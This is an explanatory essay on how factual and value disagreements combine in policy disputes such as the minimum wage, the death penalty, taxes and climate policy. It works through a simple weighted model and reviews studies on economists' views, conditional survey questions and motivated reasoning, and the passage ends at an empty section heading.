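# How confusing factual and value disputes polarises political argument

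## Factual and evaluative questions within a policy dispute

Policy arguments usually mix questions of fact with questions of value. People who quarrel over a tax, a border rule or a climate target disagree partly about what the measure will do, and partly about which of its results matter and how much. Philosophers have written about this difference since at least the eighteenth century. More recently, political scientists and psychologists have studied the claim that people often treat a factual dispute as one about values, or the reverse, and that this pushes opponents further apart. Testing that claim requires a way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart.

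A factual question is about how the world is, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage will eliminate. An evaluative question is about what is good, fair or important, such as how much a lost job should count against higher pay for the people who keep theirs. A policy position, meaning support for or opposition to a measure, depends on answers to both. Some philosophers, including Peter in *The blurred line between facts and values*, doubt that the two can always be separated, but the distinction is fairly easy to draw for the minimum wage.

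A question can be factual even when nobody has a firm answer to it. Economists at the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills for the US Congress, write in the notes to *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income* that many studies find little or no job loss from minimum-wage rises and many others find substantial losses. Economists disagree even about one recent rise in one industry. In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that the rise had reduced fast-food employment by about 3.5 per cent after two years. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, gets both positive and negative estimates across 32 versions of the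 analysis, and one of the main estimates implies a loss of roughly 0.3 per cent. Economists can disagree about these effects without disagreeing about what a job is worth.

### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be done without explaining the step. The usual reading is that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. For example, the argument "The rise will eliminate 10,000 jobs, so the government ought to reject it" lacks the premise that the benefits of the rise do not justify losing those jobs. Someone could therefore accept the number and deny the conclusion without contradicting themselves. Value judgements are not enough on their own either. Someone who believes that lost jobs matter more than pay rises still needs an estimate of how many of each the measure will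 bring before judging it.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, used the distinction to explain disagreement, separating disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither will leave the other's unchallenged. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, and again neither will let the matter rest. Their attitudes cannot both be satisfied, as when two friends want to have dinner together and one dislikes the restaurant the other has picked. The subject of an argument does not show which kind of disagreement it is. Two people who dispute whether most voters will favour a tax are arguing about attitudes, but they disagree in belief, and a poll could settle the question.

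Stevenson's earlier book, *Ethics and Language* (1944), allows for people to agree or disagree in belief independently of whether they agree in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates this with two medical researchers. They may want the same cure but disagree about whether a treatment will produce it, or agree about what each of two treatments would do but disagree about which disease should get the limited money.

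Most real disputes involve disagreement about both facts and values. Stevenson's example is a wage dispute in which a union representative holds that workers ought to get more and a company representative holds that they ought not. The two may also disagree about the cost of living and what the company can afford. Stevenson argued that the disagreement in attitude still governs the argument, for two reasons. First, it determines which facts are relevant. The wage scale of fifty years ago is not, however accurate the figure, because learning it would not change anyone's mind about current wages. Second, it determines when the argument ends. If the company comes to favour higher pay, the union drops its point about living costs even though the two still disagree about them. If they agree on every fact but still differ over pay, neither considers the matter closed.

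Stevenson argued that evidence can settle a dispute about values only to the extent that shared beliefs produce shared attitudes. Sometimes they do, since people often change what they want when they learn more about it. But differences in temperament, upbringing or social position might keep two people apart even if both had the complete scientific truth. Stevenson thought it useful to assume that evidence will bring agreement, because the assumption keeps people looking for errors in their beliefs, though he thought nothing then known made it probable. He also held that words like "good" and "ought" serve largely to move other people's attitudes. One can reject that theory of moral language and still distinguish factual from evaluative questions, since even a person who thinks value questions have correct answers must admit that an estimate of job losses does not answer them.

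### A model of a minimum-wage dispute

Some arithmetic shows how the two parts combine. Suppose a person judges a minimum-wage rise by its effects on pay and on jobs and nothing else:

Support = (weight on pay × workers who gain) − (weight on jobs × workers who lose jobs)

The numbers of workers are factual, and the weights are evaluative. Let the rise benefit 100,000 workers, and fix the weight on pay at 1. A weight of 8 on jobs then means that one lost job cancels eight pay rises. A positive score means support and a negative score means opposition. Here are four people:

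| Person | Weight on jobs | Expected job losses | Score (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 5,000 | 100 − 40 = +60 |
| Ben | 8 | 20,000 | 100 − 160 = −60 |
| Clara | 8 | 10,000 | 100 − 80 = +20 |
| Dan | 15 | 10,000 | 100 − 150 = −50 |

Anna and Ben are as far apart as supporters and opponents usually are, yet they care about the same things to the same degree. With their shared weight of 8, the rise breaks even at 12,500 lost jobs. Any estimate of job losses they both accepted would end their dispute. If a study convinced them that the figure was 9,000, both would support the rise, and if it convinced them that the figure was 16,000, both would oppose it.

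Clara and Dan already agree on the estimate, so it cannot explain their disagreement, though new evidence might still end it. Dan's break-even point is about 6,700 lost jobs, so a convincing estimate of 5,000 would make both of them supporters, and one of 14,000 would make both opponents. If they both accepted an estimate between 6,700 and 12,500, they would still disagree. The example illustrates Stevenson's caution, since both pairs disagree in attitude towards the wage rise, but only Anna and Ben's disagreement comes from a difference in belief.

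When people differ in both their values and their factual estimates, it is harder to say how much of the dispute is factual. Emil has Dan's weight of 15 and Ben's estimate of 20,000, so his score is −200, which is 260 below Anna's. If Anna first adopts Emil's estimate, her score falls by 120, and the remaining 140 is due to values. If she first adopts his weight, her score falls by 35, and the remaining 225 is due to the estimate. Neither order is more correct. Because the formula multiplies weights by estimates, the factual share of a mixed dispute need not have a single value.

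Real estimates roughly fit the same form. CBO's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) examined a bill to raise the federal minimum wage to $17 an hour by 2029. CBO estimated that the bill would directly affect 8.9 million workers and leave 0.7 million people jobless on its average estimate, or 0.5 million on its median. It gave a one-third chance of a loss between about 0.5 and 1.4 million jobs, a one-third chance of a smaller loss, and a one-third chance of either a larger loss or a gain. If all the losses fall on the directly affected workers, about 8.2 million gain on the average estimate, and the break-even weight on a job is about 12. On the median estimate it is about 17. Clara would support the bill either way. Dan would oppose it on the average and support it on the median, so his position depends on which summary of an uncertain forecast he uses. The average exceeds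 the median because large losses are a real possibility, and how much to fear them is not a purely factual question.

The formula is crude because it counts a fifty-cent pay rise the same as a five-dollar one and leaves out prices, profits and poverty (CBO expected 0.4 million fewer people in poverty). Adding these would require more estimates and more weights.

Words that sound like measurements can also contain judgements about how to weigh gains against losses. In *Own-Wage Elasticity*, Dube and Zipperer (2024) collected 88 studies and expressed each result as the percentage change in a group's employment for every 1 per cent that a minimum-wage rise adds to the group's average pay. The median among the 72 studies in academic journals is −0.13, which means that job losses cancel about 13 per cent of the extra earnings that low-wage workers would otherwise have gained. That median is a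 factual finding, but Dube and Zipperer also call any result less negative than −0.4 at most a small effect on jobs, though they say such labels are partly subjective. Someone who counts a dollar lost through joblessness as heavily as three dollars gained in pay would think a policy with a result of −0.39 did more harm than good, even though its effect on jobs would still be labelled "small".

The Kent Clark Center, which polls economists at leading American universities, separated the questions when it asked about a $9 federal minimum wage. It asked first whether the rise would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment, and then whether the costs were small enough compared with the benefits to make it a desirable policy. On the first question, Robert Hall of Stanford said that some fairly clean natural experiments had found no effects. On the second, he objected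 that the gains go to somewhat more skilled workers at the expense of the least skilled, an objection more about who bears the loss than about its size. Austan Goolsbee of Chicago answered the second question with "Depends what your social welfare function looks like". A social welfare function is an economist's rule for adding up gains and losses to different people, and the weights in the formula above are a very simple example.

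### Three kinds of polarisation and two confusions

"Polarisation" can mean several things. Policy polarisation is growing distance between groups in the policies they support. Factual polarisation is a gap between political groups in what they believe about matters of fact. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Two parties made up of people like Anna and Ben would differ over both the policy and the facts, while parties of people like Clara and Dan would differ only over the policy. Two parties could also disagree about the facts but hardly at all about the policy. For example, people with a weight of 8 would all be in favour whether they expected 2,000 or 12,000 lost jobs. The formula does not include dislike, which can arise from any of these differences or none.

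The three can also change separately. *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans* (2024) reports a survey experiment with 2,253 eligible American voters, in which a random group received correct information on income differences, immigration, climate science and defence spending. The information brought the two parties' ideals closer together on income differences and defence spending, for instance on the share of the federal budget that respondents thought should go to defence. It did not significantly narrow the gap in policy attitudes on any of the four issues. It also did not reduce hostility between the parties, or between supporters and opponents on any issue, and on defence spending hostility between supporters and opponents grew. These results come from one round of information in one online survey, but they are reason enough not to treat a change in one kind of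 polarisation as evidence of a change in another.

One confusion is to argue a value dispute as if it were factual. Clara and Dan would do this if they spent the evening trading studies of job losses, when both expect 10,000 losses and disagree about how much each one matters. The other is to argue a factual dispute as if it were about values. Anna and Ben would do this if she accused him of not caring about low-paid workers and he accused her of not caring about the unemployed, when they agree on how much weight each group deserves.

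The two mistakes may do different damage. Clara and Dan, each looking for a number that will win the argument, could drift towards different estimates even though they began by agreeing on the facts. Anna and Ben could keep their estimates but think less of each other, and their policy disagreement would continue because nobody had checked the fact that would have ended it. Both outcomes are guesses from a toy example. Showing that they happen would take separate evidence on each kind of polarisation, from people whose disagreements are less clear-cut.

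## How much political disagreement is about facts and how much about values

In 1953 the American economist Milton Friedman argued that people who disagree about economic policy mostly disagree about what the policies will do. His example was the minimum wage. He thought almost everyone in that dispute wants workers to earn a living wage, but they disagree about whether a legal minimum helps to achieve this. If Friedman was right, most opponents resemble Anna and Ben in the weighted model, who care equally about lost jobs but disagree about how many there will be. Progress in economics should then gradually reduce their disagreement.

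Researchers have two main ways of measuring how much political disagreement is about facts and how much is about values. They can measure people's predictions and values separately and see which correlates more strongly with the policies they support, or they can ask people what they would support if a particular factual claim were true.

### Economists

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, took the first approach with economists who study the effects of policy. In the summer of 1996 they sent questionnaires to labour economists and public economists (who study taxes and public spending) at the 40 American universities with the leading economics departments. Replies came from 65 labour economists, a response rate of 39 per cent, and 69 public economists, or 66 per cent.

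Each economist rated policy proposals from 0 (strong opposition) to 100 (strong support) and gave best estimates of relevant quantities, such as the change in teenage employment after a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage. Four more questions covered values: whether to redistribute more income, whether to do so if redistribution had no economic cost, how to weigh efficiency against equity, and how much responsibility lies with individuals rather than society.

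The labour and public economists disagreed a great deal about policy. Of 13 proposals, only a rise of 25 cents a gallon in the petrol tax had at least three-quarters of them on one side. Their positions were much more closely related to their values than to their estimates. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the typical correlation between a value answer and a policy rating was 0.53 for labour economists and 0.35 for public economists. The typical correlation between an estimate and a policy rating was 0.18 and 0.13 respectively. Counting only the estimates that economic theory connects to a policy raised these figures only to 0.19 and 0.15. Fuchs had earlier found something similar among 50 leading health economists, who largely agreed about what determines people's health but disagreed sharply about health policy.

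The evidence went against Friedman's own example, the minimum wage. Labour economists split almost evenly on raising it, with an average rating of 53. The median respondent expected a 10 per cent rise to cut teenage employment by 1 per cent, but a quarter expected a cut of 3 per cent or more and another quarter expected no loss. These estimates differed enough that they could have explained the split, but they accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in support. A combined score of the four value answers accounted for 51 per cent, and adding the estimates did not improve on that. Robert Whaples found in 1996 that labour economists who expected larger job losses were less keen on a rise, but he did not take their values into account.

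The results differed for other proposals. The table shows the percentage of variation in support that Fuchs and colleagues could explain using the estimates alone, values alone, and both together.

| Proposal | Estimates | Values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 3 | 51 | 51 |
| Raise welfare payments to poor families (labour economists) | 4 | 47 | 51 |
| End affirmative action | 20 | 28 | 36 |
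| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 18 | 19 | 31 |
| Fund schools from state, not local, budgets | 24 | 11 | 27 |

On school funding, the economists' estimates of how state finance would affect test scores predicted their positions twice as well as their values did. On affirmative action, their positions were related to how much of the pay gap between men and women they attributed to discrimination by employers. One likely reason for the difference is that three of the four value questions are about equality or redistribution, which are close to the aims of a minimum wage or a welfare payment. A person's views on equality are much less useful for predicting whether they think a state or a school district should pay for teachers.

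The estimates may also look less important than they are because the survey measured them badly. Fuchs and colleagues thought that the share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent was a plain factual question, but respondents' comments showed them that people could reasonably include or leave out pensions. Misunderstandings like this make any link between an estimate and a policy position look weaker. They affect the value score less, since it combines four answers and some of the errors cancel out. The questionnaire also covered only some of the relevant facts. An economist who expects a higher minimum wage to put few teenagers out of work might still oppose it because they expect it to raise prices.

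A deeper worry is that the value questions may not have measured values. Someone asked whether government should redistribute more income might just average their opinions on taxes and welfare. In an earlier version of the paper, *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), the three economists acknowledged that one could call these answers "non-specific" policy preferences. They were not persuaded, partly because value answers correlated with policy ratings more strongly than policy ratings did with one another (0.39 for labour economists and 0.20 for public economists).

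But an average of policy opinions would behave the same way. If six opinions all correlate with one another at 0.39, their average will correlate at about 0.56 with a seventh opinion of the same kind, and Fuchs and colleagues found 0.53. If seven opinions correlate at 0.20, their average will correlate at about 0.36 with an eighth, and they found 0.35. The correlations cannot show whether the economists were averaging their policy opinions or whether a real underlying value shaped all of those opinions, because both would produce much the same pattern.

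The two questions about redistribution give better evidence, because the second removed the factual part of the dispute by asking respondents to suppose that redistribution would cost the economy nothing. Under that assumption, labour economists' average support rose from 56 to 69 and public economists' from 53 to 71, so the cost clearly mattered to them. However, the spread of answers hardly changed. The standard deviation went from 23 to 26 in one group and from 21 to 19 in the other. If the economists had been disagreeing mainly about how much redistribution costs, fixing the cost at zero should have brought their answers closer together.

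### The public and taxes

Economists might be unusual. In *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), Stantcheva studied how ordinary Americans reason about income tax and the estate tax, which falls on large inheritances. In two surveys of representative samples, she asked how the taxes work, how people respond to them, who gains and loses, what is fair and how far the government can be trusted.

Republicans and Democrats gave different answers at every step. Left-leaning respondents thought current taxes were lower and less progressive than right-leaning respondents did. Republicans expected income tax to do more damage to work and entrepreneurship. The gap was wider on questions about the whole economy, such as whether tax cuts at the top end up benefiting everyone, than on questions about how individual taxpayers behave. Such factual disagreement is common in American politics, and the review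 article *Do the facts speak for themselves?* treats it as a challenge to the idea of a competent public. But the facts two parties dispute can have little to do with why they disagree about a policy.

To see which differences mattered, Stantcheva used a method from the economist Jonah Gelbach. Suppose Democrats score two points higher than Republicans on concern about inequality, and each extra point is associated with five more points of support for a tax among people who are otherwise alike. Concern about inequality then accounts for ten points of the partisan gap. Repeating the calculation for each factor gives its share of the gap. The order in which the researcher considers the factors does not change the shares, because the method assumes that the factors add up. In the weighted model they multiply, so Anna and Emil's disagreement had no single factual share, but this method would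 still produce one.

With that caveat, support for the two taxes was most closely linked to people's views on the benefits of redistribution, the fairness of inequality and inheritance, and government. These views also best explained the gap between the parties. The belief that higher taxes hurt the economy predicted opposition too, but less strongly. People who saw inequality as a serious problem, or who trusted the government, tended to favour more progressive taxes even if they expected economic harm.

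Stantcheva then tested the pattern with an experiment, showing people one of three instructional videos. The first explained who wins and who loses from a tax, the second explained the tax's economic costs, and the third covered both and the trade-off between them. The first and third increased support for more progressive taxes, but the video on costs alone had no effect.

The tax dispute may still be partly about facts. The videos explained mechanisms and avoided saying what policy ought to be, so the people who changed their minds did so after learning something factual. This fits Stevenson's point about relevance, because people's values seem to have determined which facts could change their minds. The factors that mattered most also depend partly on facts. How fair inequality seems depends partly on why some people are poor, and Stantcheva says that social preferences, meaning how people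 weigh gains and losses to others, depend on perceptions of the economy as well as on value judgements. Trust in government mixes facts and values even more, since her model represents it by the share of tax revenue that a respondent believes the government wastes, which is a factual estimate. Her evidence is strong against the idea that Americans disagree about taxes because they disagree about efficiency, but weaker against Friedman, who could reply that they disagree about other facts.

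### Asking what people would support if a fact were true

Some political scientists have defended a view close to Friedman's about the public as a whole. They argue that on the issues Americans rank as most important, most people want the same results but disagree about which policies will produce them. People often fail to notice this because their own factual beliefs seem obvious to them. Someone who thinks a policy will obviously raise wages will struggle to explain why anybody opposes it, except by supposing that the opponents do not care about wages.

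One proposed source of evidence is conditional questions, which ask people whether they would support a policy if it had a stated effect. If supporters say they would abandon a policy that caused a particular harm, they presumably care about that harm too, and disagree with opponents about whether the policy would cause it.

In the weighted model, a conditional question gives everyone the same estimate, so any remaining disagreement comes from the weights. If an interviewer asks the four people in the earlier table whether they would support a minimum-wage rise that eliminated 9,000 jobs, only Dan says no. This correctly separates Ben's opposition, which is factual, from Dan's, which comes from his weights.

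The number in the question matters, however. Clara and Dan disagree only over a middle range of job losses, so a question that supposed very few or very many would hide the difference in their values. Even people whose values are far apart will agree if the supposed harm is severe enough, since hardly anyone would keep a minimum wage that put half the country out of work. Agreement about goals can also hide differences in values. Clara and Dan both want higher pay and fewer lost jobs, and most voters want both low crime and civil liberties, but they can still disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

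Conditional questions do not always support Friedman's view, either. The psychologists Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross (1983) surveyed 500 residents of northern California about the death penalty. Supporters often say that executions deter murder, which is a factual claim. Yet respondents knew little about the evidence, and they generally said they would keep their position even if their belief about deterrence turned out to be wrong. They also tended to accept every argument on their own side. Many supporters therefore probably believed in deterrence because they favoured the death penalty, or at least did not favour it because of deterrence.

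All of this depends on people being able to say how they would react to a fact. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tested whether they can in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*. They surveyed 2,000 Americans on nine issues, including climate change, gun control, taxes on the richest 1 per cent and racial bias in policing, and each person answered on five. For each issue, respondents first guessed a statistic, such as how many of the last 20 years were among the hottest on record (19, according to NASA) or what percentage of the people shot and killed by police were black (26.4, according to the *Washington Post*).

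Lilley and Wheaton then randomly assigned respondents to one of three groups, separately for each issue. A control group gave their opinions on a related question, such as whether government should take strong action on climate change. An information group learned the true figure before answering. A hypothetical group said what they would think if the figure took each of three values, one of which was the true one. The statistic, the guess and the hypothetical values all referred to the same source, so distrust of NASA or the *Washington Post* alone should not have produced a difference between the groups.

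People in the hypothetical group said that the true figure would change their opinions, and on average their answers differed clearly from the control group's. People who actually learned the figure gave answers statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The gap came mainly from facts unwelcome to the respondent's side. Democrats, for example, had greatly overestimated the share of black people among those killed by police, and Republicans had greatly underestimated the number of record hot years. Lilley and Wheaton also tested each issue separately and found a statistically significant gap on five of the nine, but each issue had far fewer answers, so they could easily have missed smaller effects.

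At the end of the survey, people in the hypothetical group learned the true figures and gave their real opinions. On the question they had already answered hypothetically, they mostly gave the answers they had predicted. On a closely related question about the same issue, they fell short of the predicted change by almost as much as the information group had. A week later, some of the gap between predicted and actual opinions had returned even on the first question.

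The experiment's format may have made people look more open-minded than they are. Someone who sees three different figures in a row and gives the same answer each time appears stubborn, so people have some reason to change their answers. Several of the opinions that Lilley and Wheaton call normative are also at least partly factual, such as whether climate change is happening or whether the policies of Democratic mayors cause crime. The experiment therefore does not cleanly measure whether facts change values, but it does show that when people say a fact would change their minds, their statement is a poor guide to whether it will.

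If people overstate how readily they would change their minds, conditional questions will make disputes look more factual than they are in practice, which weakens the argument that Americans mostly share the same goals. This problem affects Ellsworth and Ross's result less, because their respondents said that the fact would not change their minds. Some could still have said so out of loyalty to their side, without having thought about it.

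### Why the answers differ

These studies disagree partly because their methods measure different things. Correlations show how a policy's supporters differ from its opponents, while conditional questions are about what would change people's positions. The two methods can give very different results on the death penalty. If supporters accept every argument on their own side, a survey will find a strong correlation between support and belief in deterrence, and a researcher could conclude that the dispute is factual. Yet the same people may say they would support executions whether or not they deter anyone.

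How much of a disagreement is about facts and how much about values also depends on the issue, as the results for school funding and the minimum wage suggest, and on the people involved. People like Anna and Ben would disagree about a minimum-wage rise purely over facts, while people like Clara and Dan would disagree about the same rise purely over values.

The economists' survey found something similar. Public economists and labour economists both rated a proposal to remove the cap on earnings subject to the payroll tax for Social Security, the American public pension system. Values accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in ratings among public economists and only 6 per cent among labour economists. The labour economists also rated the proposal higher, at 68 on average against 51. With samples this small, some of the difference could be chance. But both groups were academic economists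 at the same set of universities, answering in the same summer, so the share explained by values could differ much more between economists and voters, or between the 1970s and now.

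## How values shape beliefs about facts

The weighted model treats a person's weights and factual estimates as separate, but the weights may influence the estimates. Suppose Clara and Dan both start with an estimate of 10,000 lost jobs, which puts their scores 70 points apart. Clara likes the minimum-wage rise and gradually settles on a study that estimates 5,000 lost jobs. Dan dislikes it and settles on one that estimates 20,000. They are now 260 points apart, as Anna and Emil were, though neither has changed their view of how much a job matters. A researcher who divided this gap between weights and estimates would attribute much of it to the estimates, although all of it stems from the difference in weights.

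Psychologists call this kind of drift motivated reasoning: weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, not the most accurate one.

### The steps in motivated reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed research on how wishes affect thinking and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Accuracy goals usually make people think harder. In several experiments, participants who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when they assessed essays.

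A directional goal, the wish to reach a particular conclusion, affects which facts and rules people think of. They search their memory for beliefs that could support the conclusion, and sometimes combine what they find into a new theory. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe that they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and work out why their personality suits them to study. They also know things that point the other way, but these do not come to mind, so the conclusion seems to follow from the evidence. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity". People do not notice that a different wish would have led them to remember different facts.

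Kunda left out research on which information people choose to look at. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, include it in their account of partisan bias, alongside selective memory and selective evaluation. A partisan may follow only news that favours their side, remember the parts that suit it, and judge any other evidence by whether it helps that side. When evaluating arguments, people tend to accept welcome ones at face value and look for flaws in unwelcome ones. Edwards and Smith (1996) tested this and found that people scrutinise arguments more harshly when those arguments clash with their existing beliefs.

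People sometimes fail to find support for what they want to believe. Kunda argues that they want a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Strong arguments often make them accept conclusions they dislike, while uncertain facts leave them more room to believe what they want. An opponent of California's fast-food minimum wage can defend citing the job losses that Clemens and colleagues estimate, and a supporter can defend citing Dube's much smaller figure, but neither could easily defend a claim that the increase had wiped out half the industry.

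If the need for a defensible case limits how far people can go, those who are good at building cases should be able to go further. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, expects this. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, he explains that people's needs and goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as quick gut reactions, and that expert scientists are sometimes prone to this too.

The illusion of objectivity may be less common than Kunda thought. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) argue that people sometimes know that moral concerns are shaping their beliefs, and accept this. Such people would not see the influence of their values on a factual belief as a reason to give it up.

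### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper reported the best-known experiment on unwelcome evidence in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty whose views were strong and consistent. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared different states. The researchers varied which method produced which conclusion, so that a preference for one method would not be mistaken for a preference for one conclusion.

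For each study, students first saw a card giving only the result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the method and the criticisms other researchers had supposedly made of it. If the study compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, for instance, a critic might object that ten different pairs could have given the opposite result. Students rated how well the study had been done, how convincing it was, and how far their views had changed, again on the same scale.

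Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted and 3.2 points more convincing than the anti-deterrence study. Opponents favoured the anti-deterrence study by 1.8 and 2.2 points on the same measures. Reading both studies apparently pushed the groups apart, as supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

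The ratings at each step suggest how this happened. Supporters who had seen only the result of the anti-deterrence study reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported moving 0.7 points in favour. Opponents who had seen only the pro-deterrence result reported moving 0.4 points towards the death penalty, then 0.9 points against it after reading the details and criticisms. This fits Kunda's account, since the unwelcome results had some influence until students had material to argue against them.

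However, Guess and Coppock (2020) did not find this early movement when they repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 50 supporters and 68 opponents. Unwelcome results barely moved either group, even before people had read any criticism. The other results replicated very well. Each group again preferred the study that supported its view, by 2.2 to 4.1 points. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points against it.

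Guess and Coppock nevertheless reject the conclusion that the evidence polarised people, because the original experiment had no control group to show what the students would have reported without the evidence. It also relied on students' own reports of how much their attitudes had changed instead of measuring those attitudes before and after. They say no replication that did so has found polarisation. They also randomly assigned other participants to different mixes of evidence, and found that supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received, so people can think poorly of a study and still learn something from it.

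Earlier follow-up work had separated the two results. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found a substantial tendency to rate agreeable essays more highly, but saw polarisation in people's reports of how their attitudes had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes a moderate position extreme, but not often. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people judge studies by their conclusions, but it does little to show that reading mixed studies drives them apart.

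### Beliefs that mark group membership

People can want a factual claim to be true because others in their group believe it. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in such a group. Kahan attributes it to incentives. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so being wrong does them almost no harm, but disagreeing with friends, colleagues or fellow churchgoers about it might harm them a good deal. It can therefore be sensible for each person to believe what their group believes, even if large numbers of voters end up mistaken as a result.

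Kahan observed in a 2015 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group, that people with the same cultural outlook tend to agree on a range of factual questions. These include whether human carbon emissions are warming the planet, whether allowing people to carry concealed handguns raises the murder rate, whether engineers can safely bury nuclear waste, and whether the death penalty deters. The evidence on any one of these questions has no bearing on the others, so there is no logical reason why people who agree on one should agree on the rest.

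His other example is vaccination against the human papilloma virus, which can cause cervical cancer. He notes that parents with traditional views of women's roles and parents who want women and men to compete equally in public life love their daughters equally. They disagree about the factual question of whether vaccinating schoolgirls will protect them from disease or encourage them to have unprotected sex.

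The clustering shows that something other than the evidence on each question connects these beliefs. The connection may be a wish to fit in, but people who trust the same newspapers and politicians could also end up with the same beliefs without wanting any of them to be true. Kahan's post described public opinion, and testing whether a wish to fit in explains the pattern takes experiments.

### Doubting the problem because of its remedy

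People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the usual remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that this partly explains why American conservatives are more sceptical about climate science than liberals are. Most proposals to limit warming involve more regulation or new taxes, which conservatives tend to oppose.

In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a policy to deal with the rise through a carbon tax or another form of regulation, and others about a free-market policy that relied on innovations in green technology. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that only 22 per cent of Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise by at least the stated amount, against 55 per cent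 of those who read about the free-market policy. The policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

Campbell and Kay found a similar effect on the left. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how common violent home break-ins were when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The remedy should have been irrelevant in both cases. For example, a carbon tax does not change how much the planet will warm without one.

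The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If half of even the largest sample were Republicans, about 47 would have read each version of the policy, and the 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be much smaller than 33 points. Participants could also have taken the remedy proposed in a statement as a clue to its author's politics, and trusted the statement accordingly.

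Solution aversion also complicates the survey evidence about what divides people. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked people whether they believed in climate change and whether they supported a climate policy, either a cap-and-trade scheme or a carbon tax that would not raise overall revenue. Belief strongly predicted support, accounting for about 40 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation among 433 Republicans and 15 per cent among 458 Democrats. This correlation could mean that the dispute is largely factual, as Friedman would have concluded, but Van Boven and colleagues point out that it would look the same if opposition to the policies were reducing belief in the problem.

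### If it is wrong, it must do harm

In May 2015 Nebraska's legislators overrode their governor's veto and abolished the death penalty. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto note that each side claimed its position was both morally right and better in practice. Advocates of abolition said that executions were immoral and did not deter crime. The governor, Pete Ricketts, said that they were consistent with Catholic teaching and served public safety. Hardly anyone argued that executions were wrong but saved lives, or that they were just but ineffective.

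Liu and colleagues explain this as a search for moral coherence. Someone who feels that executions are wrong but thinks they prevent murders faces an uncomfortable conflict. The belief about deterrence is easier to change than the moral feeling, especially when the evidence is uncertain. People therefore come to believe that the act they condemn is also ineffective.

In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) surveyed 1,567 people about capital punishment, forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem-cell research and teaching teenagers about condoms. Participants rated how wrong each practice would be even if it achieved its aims, then estimated its costs and benefits. On all four issues, the more strongly people condemned a practice regardless of its results, the fewer benefits and the more costs they expected. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*,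 people who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease also tended to think condoms were less effective at preventing them.

Participants were visitors to a psychologist's website about morality, so they were probably not typical of the public. The question meant to set consequences aside may also have failed to do so. Lilley and Wheaton found that people are not very good at predicting what they would think if the facts were different, and someone who is sure that executions deter nobody may struggle to judge them as if they deterred crime. Some participants who seemed to condemn the death penalty on principle could have been condemning it for its results.

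Liu and Ditto therefore also ran an experiment that tried to change moral judgements directly. Participants gave their views on capital punishment before and after reading an essay that called it inherently moral or inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. The essays changed people's moral judgements, and their factual beliefs shifted in the same direction. Those who read that executions were immoral thought it more likely than before that innocent people would be executed and less likely that the penalty would prevent crime. Those who read that executions were moral shifted the other way.

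This result fits Ellsworth and Ross's survey, in which many supporters of the death penalty probably believed in deterrence because they favoured executions. Kahan argues in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning* that predictions about consequences are especially easy to distort, because they often depend on disputed evidence about how people will behave.

These routes can work together. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto describe a sequence in which an issue first takes on moral significance, people then construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral view, and others who share the view reinforce those justifications. Someone at the end of this process might sincerely say that their opinion came from the facts.

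### What thinking about values does to beliefs

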